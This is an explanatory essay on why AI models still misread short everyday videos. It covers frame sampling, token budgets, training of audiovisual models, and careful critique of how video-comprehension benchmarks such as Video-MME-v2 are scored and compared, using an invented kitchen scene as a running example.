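# Limits of AI models in understanding video and sound, and what they say about general intelligence

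## What understanding a video involves, and what narrow and general competence mean

Audiovisual comprehension is the ability to say correctly what happens in a recording, when, why and to whom, from its pictures and sound. Most adults have this ability without having studied for it, and AI models have it in part. By late 2026 the strongest models solve research-level mathematics problems but still give wrong answers to many questions about short clips that nearly every adult gets right. This gap matters because companies want to use these models in homes, vehicles and offices. It also matters to a dispute about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Some people take the gap as a sign that AGI is far off, while others expect the gap to close as earlier ones did.

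An invented clip serves as the example throughout. It lasts about two minutes, and a fixed camera films one side of a kitchen. Ruth is chopping onions at the table while Owen leans on the counter with his phone. Something is sizzling on the hob, which is out of shot to the left. Eight seconds in, Ruth says "keep an eye on that, will you?" and Owen nods without looking up. After a minute the pan begins to smoke, and a thin grey haze drifts in at the left edge of the picture. At about a minute and a half an alarm goes off, and they both look left. Ruth puts down the knife and says "great, thanks" in a flat voice, and Owen pockets his phone and walks out.

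Almost any adult could say that Owen had agreed to watch the pan, that he let it burn, that the smoke set off the alarm, and that Ruth is annoyed with him. Yet the camera never shows the pan, nobody mentions smoke, and the last thing Ruth says to Owen is a thank-you.

### The abilities involved

The viewer has to recognise what is visible and audible: two people, a knife, a phone, the haze, a sizzle, an alarm and a few spoken words. Some of these matter more than others. The haze takes up only a small part of the picture, but a viewer who missed it and named every other object in the room would not understand the story.

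Tracking change over time is a separate ability. If someone cut the clip into photographs and shuffled them, each photograph would be as recognisable as before, but nobody could tell whether Owen walked out after the pan burned or whether the pan burned because he had walked out.

The viewer must then match each sound to its source. The alarm comes from a device somewhere outside the picture, the sizzle comes from the pan, and Ruth says "great, thanks". A viewer who attributed those words to Owen would think he was thanking her for dinner. Models make mistakes of this kind. *WeMM-Video* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes openly released models that overlook important details, fail to match sounds to the events on screen, and report things for which the video offers no evidence. The team, from the Chinese company Tencent and Tsinghua University, was presenting its own model as the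 remedy, so it had a reason to emphasise the faults of others. But it also singled out identifying the speaker as a task for which its own model needed further specialised training, which suggests that the difficulty is real.

Much of the adult's account of the kitchen is inference about things the clip does not show. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a test of everyday inference from photographs and silent clips, discards any question whose answer would be obvious from a sharp close-up of the right spot, because such a question tests eyesight. This rule would exclude "Is there smoke in the room?" but keep "What is happening on the hob?" Ruth's sarcasm also has to be inferred, since her words are friendly and only her tone and the situation show that she doesn't mean them.

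Good inference also involves recognising when the evidence doesn't settle a question. Owen may leave because he is ashamed or offended, or he may be fetching a stepladder to reach the alarm. A careful viewer would say that the clip doesn't show which. Questions like this rarely make it into tests. Guo and colleagues admitted a question only if independent reviewers agreed unanimously on the answer, and they kept 522 of the 3,466 that their annotators drafted (many of the others failed the close-up rule). This is a sensible way to build a test with a defensible answer key, but the scores measure the part of comprehension on which people agree, and are little help in judging whether a model recognises when the evidence is insufficient.

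Finally, the viewer must remember earlier parts of the video. "Great, thanks" is a reproach because Ruth said "keep an eye on that" almost a minute and a half earlier. That is easy to remember in a two-minute clip, but in a feature film the remark that explains a scene may come an hour before it.

This division into recognition, change, sound sources, inference and memory is a convenience, and others divide the subject differently. *Video-MME-v2* (2026), a collection of 3,200 questions about 800 videos, has three levels. The lowest covers what is visible and audible at particular moments, including whether the tone of the sound fits the picture. The middle level covers motion, order and cause, and the top level covers reasoning about plots, social behaviour and the physical world. The Video-MME Team tested models available in early 2026 and found that wrong answers at the top level came partly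 from errors at lower levels. In the kitchen example, a model might wrongly report that Ruth is grateful because it took her words literally, missed the alarm, or lost the remark at the start. The answer would be the same in all three cases, so a low score on questions about people's feelings is weak evidence that a model lacks social understanding.

### How the clip reaches a model

A video is a rapid series of still pictures called frames. The models take in and produce units called tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of one. For pictures and sound, a part of the model called the encoder produces numbers, which become tokens that the model can process alongside those of a written question. Tang and colleagues give their model ten tokens for each second of sound, so the soundtrack of the kitchen clip would come to 1,200 tokens. The model receives these interleaved with the picture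 tokens in chronological order.

A multimodal model takes in more than one kind of data, such as text and images. An omnimodal model, such as WeMM-Video, is a multimodal model that takes in text, images, video and raw sound together. Guo and colleagues removed the sound from all the videos in their test. They sent the models from OpenAI and Anthropic a series of stills, two for every second of video up to a maximum of 500, each labelled with its time. They sent the models from Google and Meta the video file itself. An OpenAI model would therefore receive the kitchen clip as 240 stills without sound. The stills would show the haze, the glance to the left and Owen's exit, but the model would not receive the sizzle, the alarm, the request or the flat voice. A person watching the same stills might well not guess that anyone had been sarcastic.

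For most of the field's history, no system attempted the whole task. Engineers built speech recognisers that turned a recording into text, and separate action classifiers that assigned a short clip to one entry on a fixed list, such as "chopping vegetables" or "opening a door". Given the kitchen scene, the recogniser would return "great, thanks" and the classifier would return a label for what Ruth is doing with the knife. Neither output contains the story, and no third system combined them. This changed when researchers attached image encoders to large language models, which could already handle open-ended questions in text. Others did the same with sound encoders. According to *Video-MME-v2*, early video models such as LLaVA-Video and Qwen2.5-VL mostly treated a clip as a series of separate images and applied what they had learned from photographs. Omnimodal models then handled images and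 sound together. Some still use parts of the older systems. The sound encoder in WeMM-Video, for example, derives from Whisper, which began as a speech recogniser.

### Narrow and general competence

Narrow competence is good performance within a limited range of tasks, formats or conditions. General competence is good performance across a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody prepared the system for.

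"Narrow" describes the range of tasks a system can do, not how well it does them. A speech recogniser that made fewer mistakes than a professional typist when transcribing five people talking in a noisy room would be superhuman at transcription. But it could not determine whether a speaker is pleased, explain what an alarm is for, or add two numbers, and improving its transcripts would not change that. The typist makes more errors but can do all of these things. Comparing the two on transcription alone would correctly put the machine ahead, but would leave out almost everything that distinguishes them.

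A model's competence can also depend on the conditions within a single task. *Video-MME-v2* tested models that reasoned step by step before answering. This reasoning improved their scores when they received subtitles along with the pictures, but sometimes lowered them when they had only the pictures. Competence at answering questions about videos with subtitles could easily be mistaken for competence at answering questions about videos in general. Narrow and general competence are therefore both matters of degree, and anyone who calls a system "general" needs to specify which tasks and conditions they mean. Researchers have proposed formal measures of generality for this purpose.

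Evidence about competence comes mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, used to compare models. Benchmark scores are easier to interpret alongside a human baseline and a blind control. A human baseline is the score people get on the same questions, together with the conditions under which they took the test. Guo and colleagues had twenty annotators answer their 522 questions in free text, as the models did, and the annotators got 93.1% right. A blind control is a run in which the model gets the question without the picture or video, which shows how much it could score by guessing from the wording. For example, a model could answer "Why is the woman annoyed when the alarm goes off?" with "because someone burned the food" without seeing the clip.

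### Two scores of one model

In September 2026 OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra. The company presented it as the likely start of artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026), a report from the launch. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but this definition does not specify how much of that work depends on understanding scenes.

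According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 97.6% on the second version of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of a benchmark of research-level mathematics. On Guo and colleagues' everyday questions, it scored 53.6% at its highest reasoning-effort setting. Its score fell to 6.6% when the pictures and videos were removed, so most of its correct answers depended on them.

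The difference between 97.6 and 53.6 is not a meaningful measure, because the two tests have different questions and scales. The scores are puzzling when compared with what people can do. Very few adults could solve even one of the mathematics problems, but nearly all can tell that Owen forgot the pan. We can safely assume that a person who does research mathematics can also handle ordinary tasks in a kitchen, and we make such inferences about each other all the time, but this one fails for GPT-6 Astra.

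The mathematics score could be inflated. OpenAI reported it itself, and it reports the best result at any effort setting. OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because it paid for the benchmark. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, a note by Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, discloses that OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4. Training on those problems would inflate a score. But the same note reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 25% of the problems the company could see and 55% of those it could not. Memorised answers would produce the opposite pattern, although the numbers are small and concern an older model. Even if the score were heavily discounted, GPT-6 Astra would still be far better at mathematics than most people.

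Sparse sampling of the video cannot be the main explanation for GPT-6 Astra's everyday score. More than half of the benchmark consists of single photographs, where no frames are missing, and on those the model scored 55.6% against 94.1% for people. Sampling does affect the video questions, because the model received stills instead of moving video, and stills can miss things. Guo and colleagues found that raising the limit from 10 frames to 500 lifted the model's score on those questions by 17.9 points.

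The model does well on some visual tasks. OpenAI reports that it scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding buttons and other controls in screenshots of professional software. But it does poorly on other visual tasks that most people would call easier. "Narrow competence" describes this pattern, even though the model's maker presents it as a general system.

Other leading models show much the same weakness. In Scale Labs' ranking for the everyday benchmark on 22 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 55.4%. OpenAI's September model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, a difference well within the margin of error of about four points on each score. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented a successor as the company's new frontier model, so the 53.6% may understate what OpenAI's newest model can do.

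## How pictures and sound become input to a model

Software picks out some of a video's frames for the model and drops the rest. Encoders then reduce the remaining frames and the sound to a limited number of tokens. When a model gives a wrong answer about a clip, the evidence it needed may have been lost before it started on the question. How likely this is depends largely on a few settings, and simple arithmetic shows their effect.

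WeMM-Video is a useful example because Tang and colleagues published its design, while OpenAI and Google disclose much less about their leading models. It is a family of four models, the largest with 35 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Tang and colleagues report that the largest scores below Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model several versions old, on 16 of 17 general tests of video with sound. Its design shows how such a model can work, but GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 may differ from it in many ways.

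### From file to tokens

If the camera in Ruth and Owen's kitchen recorded 25 frames a second, the two-minute file holds 3,000 frames. The first decision is the sampling rate, which is the number of frames the model receives per second of video. According to *Video understanding*, Google's guide for software developers, Gemini models take one frame a second unless the developer sets a different rate. At that rate, the model would receive 120 frames of the kitchen, and the software would drop the other 2,880.

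Each of the 120 frames goes through a visual encoder. In most current models, the encoder divides the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a long list of numbers. It then adjusts each list using the others, so that the numbers for a grey patch at the left edge can reflect the kitchen around it. Another component converts the results into tokens, the form in which the language model handles words. Tang and colleagues took both components unchanged from the models they built on, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each token is a list of numbers rather than a label such as "smoke" or "knife", and it can carry a lot of information about colour, shape and position if the encoder has learned to represent it.

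Sound takes a separate route. A digital recording is a series of measurements of air pressure, and WeMM-Video uses 16,000 of them a second, or 1.92 million for the kitchen clip. Measurements at that rate can represent frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, half that rate. This range covers most of what matters in speech and the main tone of an ordinary smoke alarm, but loses the highest frequencies of a sizzle. The software divides the recording into 30-second chunks, four in this case, and the sound encoder turns each chunk into a sequence of acoustic features. A small compressing network called a Q-Former then reduces each tenth of a second, or 1,600 measurements, to one token.

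Finally, the software merges the two streams in time order and adds written timestamps. For the moment when the alarm goes off, the model receives a time of about a minute and a half as ordinary text, with the picture and sound tokens from that moment next to each other. Without this arrangement, the model would have to infer which of the clip's 1,200 sound tokens belonged with the frame in which Ruth and Owen look left.

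### What falls between the frames

If the software takes f evenly spaced frames a second, an event that begins at a random moment and is visible for d seconds has a probability of min(1, f × d) of appearing in at least one frame. Consecutive frames are 1/f seconds apart. If d is shorter than this gap, the chance that a frame falls inside the event is d divided by 1/f, which is f × d. If d is as long as the gap or longer, at least one frame is certain to show the event.

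The videos in *Video-MME-v2* average 10.4 minutes (624 seconds). The benchmark gave most of the openly released models either 64 or 512 frames per video, depending on how much input each could handle, and gave several commercial models one frame a second. When 64 frames are spread over 624 seconds, they are almost ten seconds apart, so an event lasting half a second has about a 5% chance of appearing in one. The chance rises to 41% with 512 frames and 50% with one frame a second.

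Many questions depend on more than one moment. If an answer requires two half-second events at unrelated times, a sample of 512 frames includes both in about 17% of cases, and a sample of 64 frames includes both in about 0.3%.

A fixed number of frames also becomes sparser as the video gets longer. With 512 frames, the kitchen clip would have more than four a second. In a two-hour film, the frames would be 14 seconds apart, and the half-second event would have less than a 4% chance of appearing in any of them.

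The formula covers only whether an event appears in a frame, and one frame is often not enough to recognize the event. Owen's nod might last half a second. A still from the middle of it shows him with his head lowered over his phone, as it is for most of the clip. To see a nod, the model needs at least two frames from within the movement. The chance of getting at least k frames from an event is f × d − (k − 1), where results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. For two frames of a half-second nod, the chance is zero at one or two frames a second, 50% at three, and 100% at four.

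Sparse sampling might explain why a model missed the nod, but not why it missed the haze in the kitchen, which stays in the picture for many seconds. Even with only 64 frames for the whole clip, the gap between frames would be under two seconds, so the haze would appear in several frames in a row. If the model still missed it, the fault would lie with the encoder or with the model's use of the tokens.

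### The token budget

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. Each frame takes up tokens, so developers don't send every frame. The number of tokens a video needs is its length in seconds × (frames sent per second × tokens per frame + sound tokens per second).

Google's developer page *Media resolution* gives approximate token counts for the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models. A video frame gets 70 tokens by default and 280 at the high setting, and a second of sound gets 25. A photograph gets 1,120 by default, so the same view of the kitchen would get sixteen times as many tokens in a photograph as in a video frame. If 70 tokens divided a widescreen picture evenly, each would cover one cell of a grid about eleven cells wide and six high. Encoders mix information from different parts of the picture, so the division isn't this neat, but the grid gives an idea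 of how coarse the view is.

For a two-hour film, or 7,200 seconds, the default settings give 7,200 × (1 × 70 + 25) = 684,000 tokens, which fits in a million-token context window. The high setting gives about 2.2 million, which is too many. Google's video guide gives slightly different counts (66 or 258 tokens per frame and 32 per second of sound), but they lead to the same result. According to the guide, a million-token window holds about three hours of video at low resolution and one hour at high.

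The table applies the formula to other choices for the same film, using the counts from *Media resolution*. The last column gives the chance that a half-second event appears in at least one frame.

| Frames a second | Tokens per frame | Tokens for two hours | Half-second event appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 684,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 280 | 2,196,000 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 280 | 684,000 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 70 | 1,188,000 | 100% |
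| 24 (every frame) | 70 | 12,276,000 | 100% |

The first and third rows both use 684,000 tokens, enough for either one coarse frame every second or one sharper frame every four seconds. Sharper frames are better for reading the address on an envelope, while the more frequent coarse frames are better for seeing who threw the first punch. A question about a whole film may need both, but on a fixed token budget the developer has to choose between them before knowing which details will matter.

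Google recommends the 70-token setting for most tasks that involve recognizing or describing actions, and the 280-token setting only for videos with dense text or small details. This is reasonable advice for someone who knows what is in the video, but a developer who hadn't watched the kitchen clip would have no reason to choose the high setting to capture its small detail, the haze. Gemma 4, an openly released Google model, has five settings from 70 to 1,120 visual tokens, and NVIDIA similarly recommends low settings for video and high ones for small print.

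Not every model or service offers the million-token window. The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 accepts at most 60 seconds of video at one frame a second, so it would see the kitchen clip only up to the moment the pan begins to smoke. Google Cloud's *Video understanding*, written for business customers, lists maximum lengths of about 45 minutes with sound and an hour without. Under those limits, a user would have to split a two-hour film into several pieces, and the model would answer questions about the end without access to the beginning.

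### What more frames achieve in practice

*Video-MME-v2* reports results for several models with both 64 and 512 frames, which makes it possible to measure the effect. The table shows five models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series, all of which reasoned step by step before answering. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. Scores run from 0 to 100 and reward consistent answers to related questions.

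| Model | With subtitles, 64 frames | With subtitles, 512 frames | Pictures only, 64 frames | Pictures only, 512 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 30.6 | 39.1 | 20.7 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 26.7 | 25.1 | 16.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25.8 | 23.9 | 15.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29.6 | 31.4 | 17.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.2 | 26.2 | 13.7 | 19.5 |

The largest model gained 8.5 points with subtitles and 9.6 without them. Two others did worse with eight times as many frames. With 800 videos, chance could move a score by about a point, and the two models' drops with subtitles were not much larger than that. Their drops without subtitles are less likely to be due to chance, and either way, neither model benefited from the extra frames.

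Size does not explain the pattern, since the 9B model gained and the 122B model lost. The two models that did worse use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but so does the 397B model, which gained the most. The Video-MME Team treats the largest model's gain as a sign of how much the ability to handle long inputs matters, and the losses may have a related cause. Extra frames add evidence, but they also add hundreds of pictures irrelevant to the question, and a model that is poor at finding the relevant ones could do worse as a result. Nobody has shown that this happened to the 122B and 35B models.

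Going from 64 frames to 512 makes a half-second event eight times as likely to appear, but the largest rise in score, which came without subtitles, was only from 20.7 to 30.3. This is partly because many questions are about things that stay in view for a long time. For questions about counting repeated actions, the benchmark's annotators were also told to avoid actions so fast that a low sampling rate would miss them. This is fair to the models, but it means the comparison probably understates how much sparse sampling hurts performance on footage where quick movements matter, such as a fight or a card trick.

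Some questions require more frames, but extra frames don't help a model that can't use them. A model's ability to use them depends on its training.

### How training teaches a model to use the tokens

Tang and colleagues started with Qwen models that could process text and pictures, but not sound. They trained the models to process sound, and then to understand sound and pictures together, in three stages of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

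In the first stage they trained only the Q-Former, the component that compresses sound into tokens. They used recordings paired with text, such as speech with its transcript, to get sound into a form that the existing language model could use. In the second stage they trained everything except the visual encoder on a mixture of text, pictures, sound and video with sound. The third stage was the same except that the inputs were much longer, including long videos and sets of several videos.

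They left the visual encoder unchanged because they judged it strong enough already. This saves effort and preserves what the encoder does well, but it also preserves its weaknesses. If the encoder produces nearly the same numbers for a thin haze and a pale wall, no amount of video in these three stages can change that. The rest of the model can only learn to make better use of those numbers.

Three more stages followed. In the first, the model learned from several stronger or more specialised "teacher" models. In the second, the team reduced the model's tendency to repeat the same words endlessly by training it against examples of its own repetitive answers. The last was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. For this stage, the team removed tasks that the model could already solve reliably and added longer inputs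 with more frames.

The training data came to about 1.2 trillion tokens, of which 45.4%, or some 545 billion, were video with matching sound, the largest share of any type. Video takes many tokens to represent. At Google's default rates, the kitchen clip alone would take 11,400 tokens, about as many as 8,500 words of English, and it contains only one minor household incident. The share of tokens is therefore a poor measure of how many different situations the training data covers.

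Captioning was the largest task in the training data, at 37.7%. The captions described fast action in sports, video games and dance, as well as speech, background sound and events in films, interviews and live shopping broadcasts. Tang and colleagues say they synthesised the captions that combine sound and pictures, which in this field usually means that another model wrote them. If so, those captions would also leave out whatever that model overlooked. For example, a caption for the kitchen clip that mentioned the onions, the phone and the alarm but not the haze would teach a model trained on it to leave out the haze too.

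The team regards joint reasoning about sound and pictures as a major bottleneck, and says that verifiable data for it is "naturally scarce in the wild". In reinforcement learning, each attempt needs a reward, so something has to determine whether the answer is right. A short program can do this for a mathematics problem with a known solution, and there are huge numbers of such problems. But no program can check whether Ruth is being sarcastic, so someone has to watch the clip and other people have to agree with the verdict. Guo and colleagues needed questions of roughly this kind for their everyday benchmark, and discarded most of those their annotators drafted.

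In response, Tang and colleagues collected reasoning tasks from real audiovisual material. They also added large amounts of reasoning about science and general knowledge from text and still images, hoping the skill would carry over to video. For open-ended tasks in the last stage, which no fixed rule could score, they based rewards on scoring guidelines and on agreement with a teacher model, whose mistakes the trained model can also learn.

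This scarcity may partly explain why models are so much better at research mathematics than at everyday scenes. The explanation fits the scores, and it would mean that the gap depends more on how easily answers can be checked than on how hard the material is to understand. But the remark about scarcity comes from one team describing its own, fairly small model. Companies with larger budgets may have found ways around the problem, though their scores on everyday questions suggest that they have not yet solved it.

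### What reasoning can recover

A model cannot get more information out of the tokens than they contain, however long it reasons about them. The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, makes this exact. If the answer depends on the recording only through the tokens, then I(recording; answer) ≤ I(recording; tokens), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A model may still guess correctly what happened between two frames. If one frame shows a cup on the edge of a table and the next shows pieces on the floor, the cup presumably fell. But the model infers this from general knowledge about cups, and the inference fails when something unusual happened between the frames, such as somebody pushing the cup.

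Reasoning can, however, help a model use evidence in the tokens that a quick answer would overlook. WeMM-Video can either answer immediately or reason first. According to Tang and colleagues, reasoning raised the largest version's score from 66.5 to 72.6 on AV-SpeakerBench, a test centred on people speaking in videos, and from 57.8 to 69.4 on SciVideoBench, which uses videos of scientific experiments. If the model received the same frames in both modes, as seems likely, the additional correct answers came from information already in the input. But on VSI-Bench, a test of judging layouts and distances from video, the score fell from 62.7 to 57.2 with reasoning.

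A model can also go back to the video file to retrieve frames that the software dropped. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a feature that does this, which Google introduced in September 2026. The model requests parts of the video as it works, instead of taking in the whole video at a fixed rate. It can read the transcript, listen to a stretch of sound, or load a few seconds of video again at a higher frame rate. The higher rate could catch Owen's nod, which one frame a second would miss or leave ambiguous. The feature was available at first on three of Google's smaller Flash and Flash-Lite models.

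Doshi and Lučić report that it cut tokens by up to 88% and costs by up to 66%, and improved accuracy by up to 7%. These are the company's own best cases, and PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%*, a trade-press report, notes that the cost and accuracy figures come from different benchmarks. The savings are much larger than the gain in accuracy, which suggests that on these tests a fixed rate wasted many tokens but did not often miss the information needed to answer.

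Some information is lost no matter how many times a model returns to the recording. WeMM-Video's sound encoder would still receive nothing above 8,000 hertz. Google's guide describes the sound in its standard mode as a single channel, which removes the left-right differences that let a listener with headphones tell where an alarm is coming from. A second look passes through the same visual encoder as the first, so a higher resolution helps only if that encoder can represent the relevant detail.

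A model that chooses what to load also needs a reason to look in the right place. The transcript of the kitchen clip contains only Ruth's request and her "great, thanks". Someone who read only those two lines would conclude that Owen had done as Ruth asked. A model that started from the transcript could conclude the same and never load the sound of the alarm or the frames that show the haze.

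## How comprehension is tested, and how the tests mislead

Two benchmarks from the same team give very different impressions of how well models understand video, and the older one alone would suggest that the problem is nearly solved. Models now score in the high 80s out of 100 on Video-MME, released in 2024. On its successor, Video-MME-v2, released in April 2026, the best model at the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.4, while human experts scored 90.7.

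The abstract of *Video-MME* describes the test as the first full-spectrum benchmark of its kind. According to Epoch AI's reference page, it has 2,700 multiple-choice questions about 900 videos, which range from under two minutes to about an hour long. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly.

Video-MME is now close to saturation, the point at which the best models score too high for a benchmark to tell them apart. In results that Tang and colleagues published in November 2026, Gemini 3 Flash scores 88.6 on Video-MME with sound, only 4.7 points above their own 4-billion-parameter model, which scores 83.9. On Video-MME-v2, the gap grows to 15.1 points, with scores of 63.2 and 48.1.

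### How Video-MME-v2 works

The team wrote four questions about each of the 800 videos, 3,200 in all, spread evenly over the benchmark's three levels, from recognition to complex reasoning. Every question has eight options, so random guessing gets 12.5% right. At least one wrong option is written to seem plausible to someone who caught only part of the evidence. For the kitchen clip, such an option might be "Ruth is thanking Owen for taking the pan off the heat."

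Models may have seen popular videos, or text about them, during training. To limit this, the team chose mostly recent videos, with over 80% dating from 2025 or later and nearly 40% from after October 2025. Annotators also excluded classic films, television programmes and the best-known work of famous online creators. To find questions whose wording gives away the answer, the team gave Gemini 3 Pro the text alone and removed the questions it could answer.

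The four questions about a video form a group, and the main score depends on how many of the four the model answers correctly. One of the two types of group, the consistency group, tests a single ability in several ways. For counting, the questions might ask for the number of players in one frame, the number of different actions in a short stretch, the number of times one action is repeated, and the number of segments in the whole video. If the model answers N of the four correctly, the group scores (N/4)². One correct answer gets 6.25% of the credit, two get 25%, three get 56.25%, and four get all of it.

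The questions in a coherence group follow a chain of reasoning. For the kitchen scene, a model might be asked, in order, what Ruth asked Owen to do, what he was doing instead, what set off the alarm, and why she says "great, thanks". Credit stops at the first error, so a model that misses only the first question scores zero. This rule is meant to deny credit for a correct conclusion reached without the steps leading to it.

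The team describes this rule in two slightly different ways. The paper says the unbroken run of correct answers from the start counts towards the score. The *Video-MME-v2* web page says the cut-off applies "on top of" the non-linear scoring, which suggests that the run is also squared. A chain with an error only at the last step would earn 75% without squaring and 56.25% with it.

### What the group score adds

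Gemini 3 Pro answered 66.1% of the questions correctly, but its group score was 49.4. *Video-MME-v2* takes the gap as evidence that even the strongest models often fail to answer related questions consistently. But the formula lowers the score of anyone who makes mistakes, unless all the mistakes fall in the same groups.

The size of this effect is easy to work out for the consistency groups. Suppose that a model has the same probability p of answering each question correctly, and that an error on one question makes an error on the next neither more nor less likely. The fraction correct in a group of four, N/4, then has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/4. Since the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, the expected score is

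p² + p(1 − p)/4.

At p = 0.661, the formula gives 0.437 + 0.056 = 0.493, or 49.3, close to the reported consistency score of 50.8. The formula therefore explains most of the fall from 66.1 without assuming that the model is especially prone to contradicting itself.

The table repeats the calculation for other entrants, using the paper's results with subtitles or sound.

| Entrant | Accuracy | Consistency score if errors are independent | Reported consistency score |
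|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94.9 | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1 | 49.3 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.1 | 43.3 | 44.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 60.5 | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, 512 frames | 55.9 | 37.4 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 37.4 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 24.0 | 10.3 | 9.9 |

Every reported score, including the human one, is within two points of what it would be if errors were independent. With the same accuracy, Gemini 3 Pro could have scored anywhere from 45.1, if it got two or three answers right in every group, to 66.1, if it got all four or none. A correlation of only about 0.1 between answers in the same group would account for its actual score. The correlation is about the same for the human experts, so the model is about as consistent as they are, relative to how many questions each gets right.

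The calculation assumes that all questions are equally difficult, which is not exactly true. The team found that accuracy stayed roughly level across the four positions in consistency groups, but individual questions can still differ widely. The expected score rises if some whole groups are harder than others, and falls slightly if hard and easy questions are mixed within a group. The accuracies in the table also cover both types of group. If Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy in consistency groups alone was 67.3%, independent errors would produce exactly 50.8, so the small excess over 49.3 may not be meaningful.

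If counting were a single skill that a model either had or lacked, its correct answers would cluster and its group score would be closer to 66. Instead, the answers are nearly independent, so a correct answer to one counting question barely helps predict whether the model will get the next one right. This is a reason not to infer a general ability from one impressive answer, but the group score adds little information beyond accuracy.

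The same problem affects a "robustness ratio" that the team calculates by dividing the overall group score by accuracy. The ratio is about 75% for Gemini 3 Pro and 40% for LLaVA-Video-7B, and the team reads the lower figure as a sign of weaker consistency. If errors were independent, the ratio for consistency groups would be (1 + 3p)/4, where p is accuracy. It would therefore rise automatically with accuracy, and would be 75% and 43% for these two models.

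Coherence groups are harder to judge. If the questions were equally difficult and errors were independent, Gemini 3 Pro would score 39.4 with credit proportional to the length of its unbroken run of correct answers, and 29.7 with credit proportional to the square of that length. It actually scored 47.0. Its correct answers could support one another, but the questions also get harder along the chain, and easy early questions make long runs more likely. Suppose its accuracy fell from 85% on the first question to 70%, 60% and then 50%, an average of about 66%. Independent errors would then give 49.5 under the proportional rule and 35.4 under the squared one. Without knowing which rule the team used, we can't tell whether rising difficulty alone explains the score.

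Plain accuracy is therefore the better summary of the gap between models and people on this test. Gemini 3 Pro got 33.9% of the questions wrong and the experts got 5.1% wrong, so the model made between six and seven times as many errors, a large gap that doesn't depend on the formula.

### Numbers that don't belong together

Video-MME-v2 yields both an accuracy and a group score, and later papers do not always specify which one they are quoting. Tang and colleagues list 63.2 for Gemini 3 Flash and 36.3 for Qwen3-Omni-30B without naming the measure. The original paper reports an accuracy of 61.1 and a group score of 42.5 for Gemini 3 Flash, and 34.1 and 17.1 for Qwen3-Omni-30B. The figures from Tang and colleagues are almost certainly accuracies, since both are much closer to the original accuracies than to the group scores.

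Their largest model, WeMM-Video-35B, has an accuracy of 54.9 in the same table, below Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy of 66.1. Gemini 3 Pro's well-known score of 49.4 uses a different measure, so a reader who compared it with 54.9 would wrongly conclude that a fairly small open model had overtaken Google's flagship of early 2026.

Separating accuracy from group score also explains much of the conflict between the two benchmarks. Gemini 3 Flash scores 88.6 on Video-MME but has a group score of 42.5 on Video-MME-v2, a drop of 46 points. About 27 of those points come from lower accuracy, because the questions, options and videos are different. The other 19 or so come from the change in scoring rule.

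Even on the same benchmark, a model's reported score can differ between papers. *MeSD* (2026), which describes a training method for small video models, reports an accuracy of 21.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Video-MME-v2 with 64 frames and no subtitles. The original Video-MME-v2 paper reports about 25% for the same model with the same number of frames. The model trained with the new method reached 28.4%, a gain of seven points over the first baseline and about three over the second. Different prompts or software settings could explain the discrepancy, but it is a good reason to distrust small improvements when comparing results across papers.

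Scores on a newer benchmark, *OmniCompass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), need the same careful reading. *OmniCompass* tested 50 models on questions about what happens in a video, when, and where in the picture. Each question has two versions, one in words alone and one with a reference image that identifies the person or thing concerned. On the multiple-choice part, a model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly, so a model that was right 70% of the time on each version, with independent errors, would score 49%. On the parts about time and place, the score is the smallest of three overlaps: between the first answer and the correct one, between the second answer and the correct one, and between the two answers.

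Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest on the visual part of the benchmark, with 42.8%, and Kimi K3 was the top open model, with 39.6%. Both results are newer than any in the original Video-MME-v2 table. A score of 42.8% does not mean that Gemini 3.8 Flash answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It also can't show whether models have improved since Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.4, because that score came from a different test.

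### Why scores can be too high

Guessing is the simplest reason. If a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses among m options on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/m. Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.1% with eight options, which corresponds to knowing about 61% of the answers. With the same knowledge, it would score 71% on a test with four options. Guessing probably helps more than this, because a model that can rule out a few options has fewer to choose from.

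A model may also use a shortcut, reaching the right answer without the ability under test. The wording alone may be enough, as with the question about why Ruth is annoyed. Filtering with Gemini 3 Pro removes the questions that model could solve from text, but a model with different knowledge might still solve some of the rest that way. The main results table of Video-MME-v2 compares runs with and without subtitles or sound but includes none without the pictures, so it doesn't show how much of each score depends on seeing the video. Guo and colleagues measured this for GPT-6 Astra with their blind control.

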